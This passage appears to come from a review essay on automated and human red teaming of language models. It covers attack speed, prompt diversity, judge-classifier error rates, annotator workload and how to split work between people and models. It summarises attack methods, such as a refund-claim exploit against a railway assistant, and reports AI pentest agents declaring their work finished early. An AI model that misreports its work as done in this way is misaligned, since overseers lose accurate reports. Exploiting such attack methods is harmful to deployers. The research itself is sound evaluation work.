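People who solved a Crucible challenge by hand took a median of 1.5 minutes, and those who used automation took 11.6. Mulla and colleagues report that the manual solves were 5.2 times faster, although the two medians differ by a factor of nearly eight. They warn that the comparison isn't fair, because people don't write programs for challenges they can solve in two minutes. The times were measured from a user's first attempt, so they exclude any programming done beforehand.

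In another Dreadnode paper, *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026) write that their red-teaming agent reduces weeks of work to hours. A tester describes the goal in ordinary language, and the agent picks from more than 45 kinds of attack, runs them and writes the report. This could well reduce cognitive load, since 45 methods are hard to keep in mind. However, their evidence is a case study on one model, with no comparison group doing the same job by hand.

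A fast attacker may also stop too soon. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) tested AI agents and human professionals on a real computer network. The professionals reported flaws throughout their allotted time, while most of the agents declared the work finished early, one in under 20 minutes. An agent called ARTEMIS kept going for much longer, so better agents can avoid this problem.

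### Diversity

Training a model to attack more successfully can make its attacks less varied. When Perez and colleagues rewarded their model most strongly for drawing offensive replies from a chatbot, 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", because asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible worked so well. When the reward was weaker, the questions were about as effective and varied as those written by people paid to provoke other chatbots.

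Perez and colleagues also listed the 100 phrases most closely linked to offensive replies and found that 37 never appeared in the human dataset. They conclude that models find failures people miss. That is probably true, but they did not count how many of the human testers' failures the model missed.

*How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) ran AI attackers 400 times against the same vulnerable computer system. Gemini Flash-Lite broke in fully in 85% of its runs. GPT-4o-mini did so in 56%, but it took 98 different routes in 100 runs. All the models needed about 30 seconds for their first successful step.

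In the comparison on a real network, the professionals found 49 distinct flaws. Each person found between three and 13, and most flaws were found by only one or two people each. Mulla and colleagues did not count distinct weaknesses, so the Crucible results don't show whether automation found different ones than manual attacks did.

Most diversity scores measure how different the attacks look, so they can rise without anyone finding a new kind of failure. Suppose a model finds that the railway's assistant treats a refund claim as settled once someone mentions the form. It then rewrites this attack as a poem, in Spanish, and from the point of view of a student, a pensioner and a tour guide. These versions share less wording and fill more cells of the grid, but they all exploit the same weakness.

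In *Rainbow Teaming*, this happened even with a full grid. Without the filter for similar prompts, the program reused the same effective prompts in many cells. The stored attacks succeeded 99% of the time, but their overlap was 0.79 on a scale where 1 means identical wording, compared with 0.42 with the filter. The filter lowered success to 92%, and because it only detects similar wording, it can't tell when differently worded attacks succeed for the same reason.

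A more varied set of findings can also contain more false ones. In one comparison in *Large Empirical Case Study* (2026), automated runs with three different strategies reported 16 findings, but only two were real attacks. Three runs from the same starting point reported seven, and three were real. The numbers are too small to show which method is better, but counting unchecked findings would have made the varied strategies look more than twice as productive.

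A better measure would count the causes of confirmed failures. The railway could fix the problem with the form and rerun all the successful attacks. The attacks that stop working probably relied on the same weakness, even if they looked different.

### How many outputs people must check

A judge model can label almost every response correctly and still miss many of the failures. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compared eight automated judges with human labels on 1,040 responses, 48 of which people had labelled as failures. The HarmBench classifier, a widely used judge, made only 27 mistakes, but 21 of them were missed failures. Llama Guard 3 made 23 mistakes and missed only three failures. OpenAI's moderation tool found only 13 of the 48 failures, but it also raised 45 false alarms, so the failure rate it produced, 5.6%, was close to the human figure of 4.6%.

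Suppose the developer with 20 safety rules has a model make 20,000 attempts, of which 200 really succeed. The judge gives these results:

| | Judge reports a failure | Judge reports no failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failure | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Acceptable output | 180 | 19,620 | 19,800 |
| Total | 300 | 19,700 | 20,000 |

The judge is wrong about 260 outputs, or 1.3%. To estimate this error rate to within about one percentage point, people need to check a random sample of about 500 outputs. STAR's annotation took 11.6 minutes per conversation, and at that rate the check would take about 97 hours.

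The same sample is nearly useless for estimating how many failures the judge misses. On average, it contains five real failures, including two that the judge missed. It has a 13% chance of containing none of the 80 missed failures. In that case, by the rule of three, the judge could have missed as many as 120, the same number it found.

The developer could instead check all 300 reported failures, which takes 58 hours, and then sample only from the outputs that the judge passed. If the judge passed N outputs, M of which are missed failures, and people check n of them, the margin of error on the estimate of M is about

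1.96 × √(M × (N − n) / n)

If people check 500 of the 19,700 outputs the judge passed, the estimate of 80 missed failures has a margin of error of 109 either way. Reducing the margin to 20 would require checking about 8,500 outputs, which would take around 1,640 hours. If failures were ten times as common and the judge missed the same share, checking about 1,300 passed outputs would give the same relative precision. People therefore have to read the most outputs when failures are rare, and tired or bored annotators are also most likely to overlook rare failures.

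Using several judges can reduce how much a person has to read. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, all eight judges agreed that 10 responses were failures and that 918 were not, and they disagreed about the other 112. Someone who read only the 122 responses that at least one judge flagged would have found at least 45 of the 48 failures, because Llama Guard, one of the eight, missed only three. If the judges flagged the same share of the developer's 20,000 outputs, the developer would read about 2,350. It would still need to read a random sample of the rest, since judges that share a weakness can all miss the same failure.

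*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) estimates false alarms by having experts check some outputs from each of several groups. This shows how many reported failures are wrong, but to find the failures that the judge missed, people also have to check outputs it passed.

One check is not enough for every later test. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges that had done well in validation became less reliable when the attack or the tested model changed. Chouldechova and colleagues explain how this distorts comparisons:

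expected success rate = (share of real failures caught × true rate) + (share of acceptable outputs wrongly reported × (1 − true rate))

In one example, two systems each fail half the time, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The judge misses more failures from the first system and raises more false alarms on the second, so the measured failure rates are 46% and 60%. The same problem could distort a comparison between people and models, because machine-written attacks can produce strange answers that the judge mislabels. The developer should check samples from each group separately, without telling annotators whether a person or a model wrote each attack.

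Human labels are not perfect either. On a set of 100 answers, Samvelyan and colleagues found that people agreed with each other 83% of the time and with GPT-4 81% of the time. However, a judge is more likely to make mistakes during a search for attacks than on an ordinary set of answers. In their cybersecurity tests, an automatic judge marked every stored attack as successful, while human experts accepted between 80% and 94%.

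### When people review a model's suggestions

Asking annotators to correct the judge's verdict seems likely to save time. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested this approach on a different task, in which 410 crowdworkers labeled quotes from community conversations by theme, with five workers per quote. Some workers saw no suggestions, while others saw a model's labels, either as text or already highlighted.

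The suggestions did not save time. In the main experiment, workers without them took an average of 54.3 seconds per quote, and those with suggestions from GPT-4 took between 66.2 and 78.8 seconds. Workers with suggestions also had to answer an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were, which may explain the difference.

The labels changed much more. Without suggestions, the majority's labels overlapped with GPT-4's by 40%, and the overlap rose to between 81% and 87% when workers saw its suggestions. Telling workers that the suggestions came from AI did not prevent this. Workers who saw suggestions also felt more confident, although they did no better on questions that checked whether they understood the task.

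When the researchers used the assisted labels to grade GPT-4, its score rose from 0.47 to 0.79 out of 1, although its answers were the same. A developer could make the same mistake by showing annotators a judge's verdicts and then using the labels they corrected to measure the judge's accuracy. Annotators who tended to accept "no failure" verdicts would make missed failures seem rarer than they are.

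These labels were subjective, and the workers were not experts. Some may have changed their minds because GPT-4's output showed them something they had missed. Annotators checking whether the railway's assistant promised a refund may be harder to sway because their rule is clearer. Still, when labels will be used to measure a judge's errors, people should label the sample before they see its verdicts. Showing them the verdicts first is less risky when the aim is to find failures, as long as nobody uses the resulting labels to measure the judge.

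### Dividing the work between people and models

Most proposals combine people and models but give people different jobs. Radharapu and colleagues want machines to identify common problems so people can concentrate on rare ones. Mulla and colleagues want people to find a promising line of attack and a program to try many variations of it. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* also favours combining automation with human oversight.

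Mulla and colleagues' data offer little support for their proposal. Users who combined manual and automated sessions solved 63.1% of their challenges, while those who used only automated sessions solved 76.9%. Combining the methods may not have caused the lower rate, since people who began by hand and then wrote a program had often failed first. Testing whether it did would require assigning the methods at random.

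In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) give models much more of the work. A person states a goal, such as getting a system to write malware. One model then writes specific examples and a scoring guide, another writes attacks, and a judge model uses the guide to score the results. The trained attacker also improved on goals it had not seen in training. Testing a new harm is therefore quick, but a mistake in the scoring guide could affect both the attacks and the judgments. To partly guard against this, the researchers use separate detectors for the final test on new goals. They describe automation as a complement to human red teaming rather than a replacement for it.

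CSET (2024) makes a similar distinction, based on a visit to that year's DEF CON. Participants had to show that a prompt was statistically likely to produce a bad answer. Software handled much of the repetition but could not help them decide which failures to look for. Human judges evaluated every report by hand and worked nonstop through the weekend, so human review remained a bottleneck even when the attempts were automated.

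There is a strong case for automating routine attempts when the attack is already known. Sending it to another system or repeatedly rewording it requires little judgment and tends to make testers tired and repetitive. Making 20,000 attempts by hand would take about 3,870 hours at STAR's pace. Automation also spares testers from writing abusive text.

However, testers learn from routine attempts. A tester may need fifty dull conversations before she can recognise the odd reply that leads to a new attack. If a model conducts all of those conversations, she sees only the outputs that a judge reports, and these may not include the odd reply. An organiser that stops hiring beginners may also have fewer experts later. Both concerns are plausible, but none of these studies measured how testers gain skill.

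Moving people from attacking to reviewing may not make the work less distressing. Someone who reads only reported failures sees a much higher share of harmful material than a tester, some of whose conversations are harmless. Reviewers may also spend much of their time on false alarms. In *Large Empirical Case Study*, only five of the 26 findings from the most productive run were real.

In *Human Expertise for AI Red-Teaming and Scalable Evaluation*, Qian, Chandhiramowuli and colleagues (2026) proposed a workshop on this conflict between scale and the well-being of testers. Their ideas include shared libraries of scenarios and ways of checking automated results against experts' judgments. A shared library would save each organiser from writing scenarios from scratch, but if everyone uses the same one, their tests will all have the same gaps.

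The developer could let models make most of the routine attempts and have people make a random 5%. The same annotators would judge both sets without knowing whether a person or a model had made each attempt. With 1,000 human attempts, or about 190 hours of testing, the developer could see whether people still find kinds of failure that the models miss, and reduce the human share for harms where people find no such failures.
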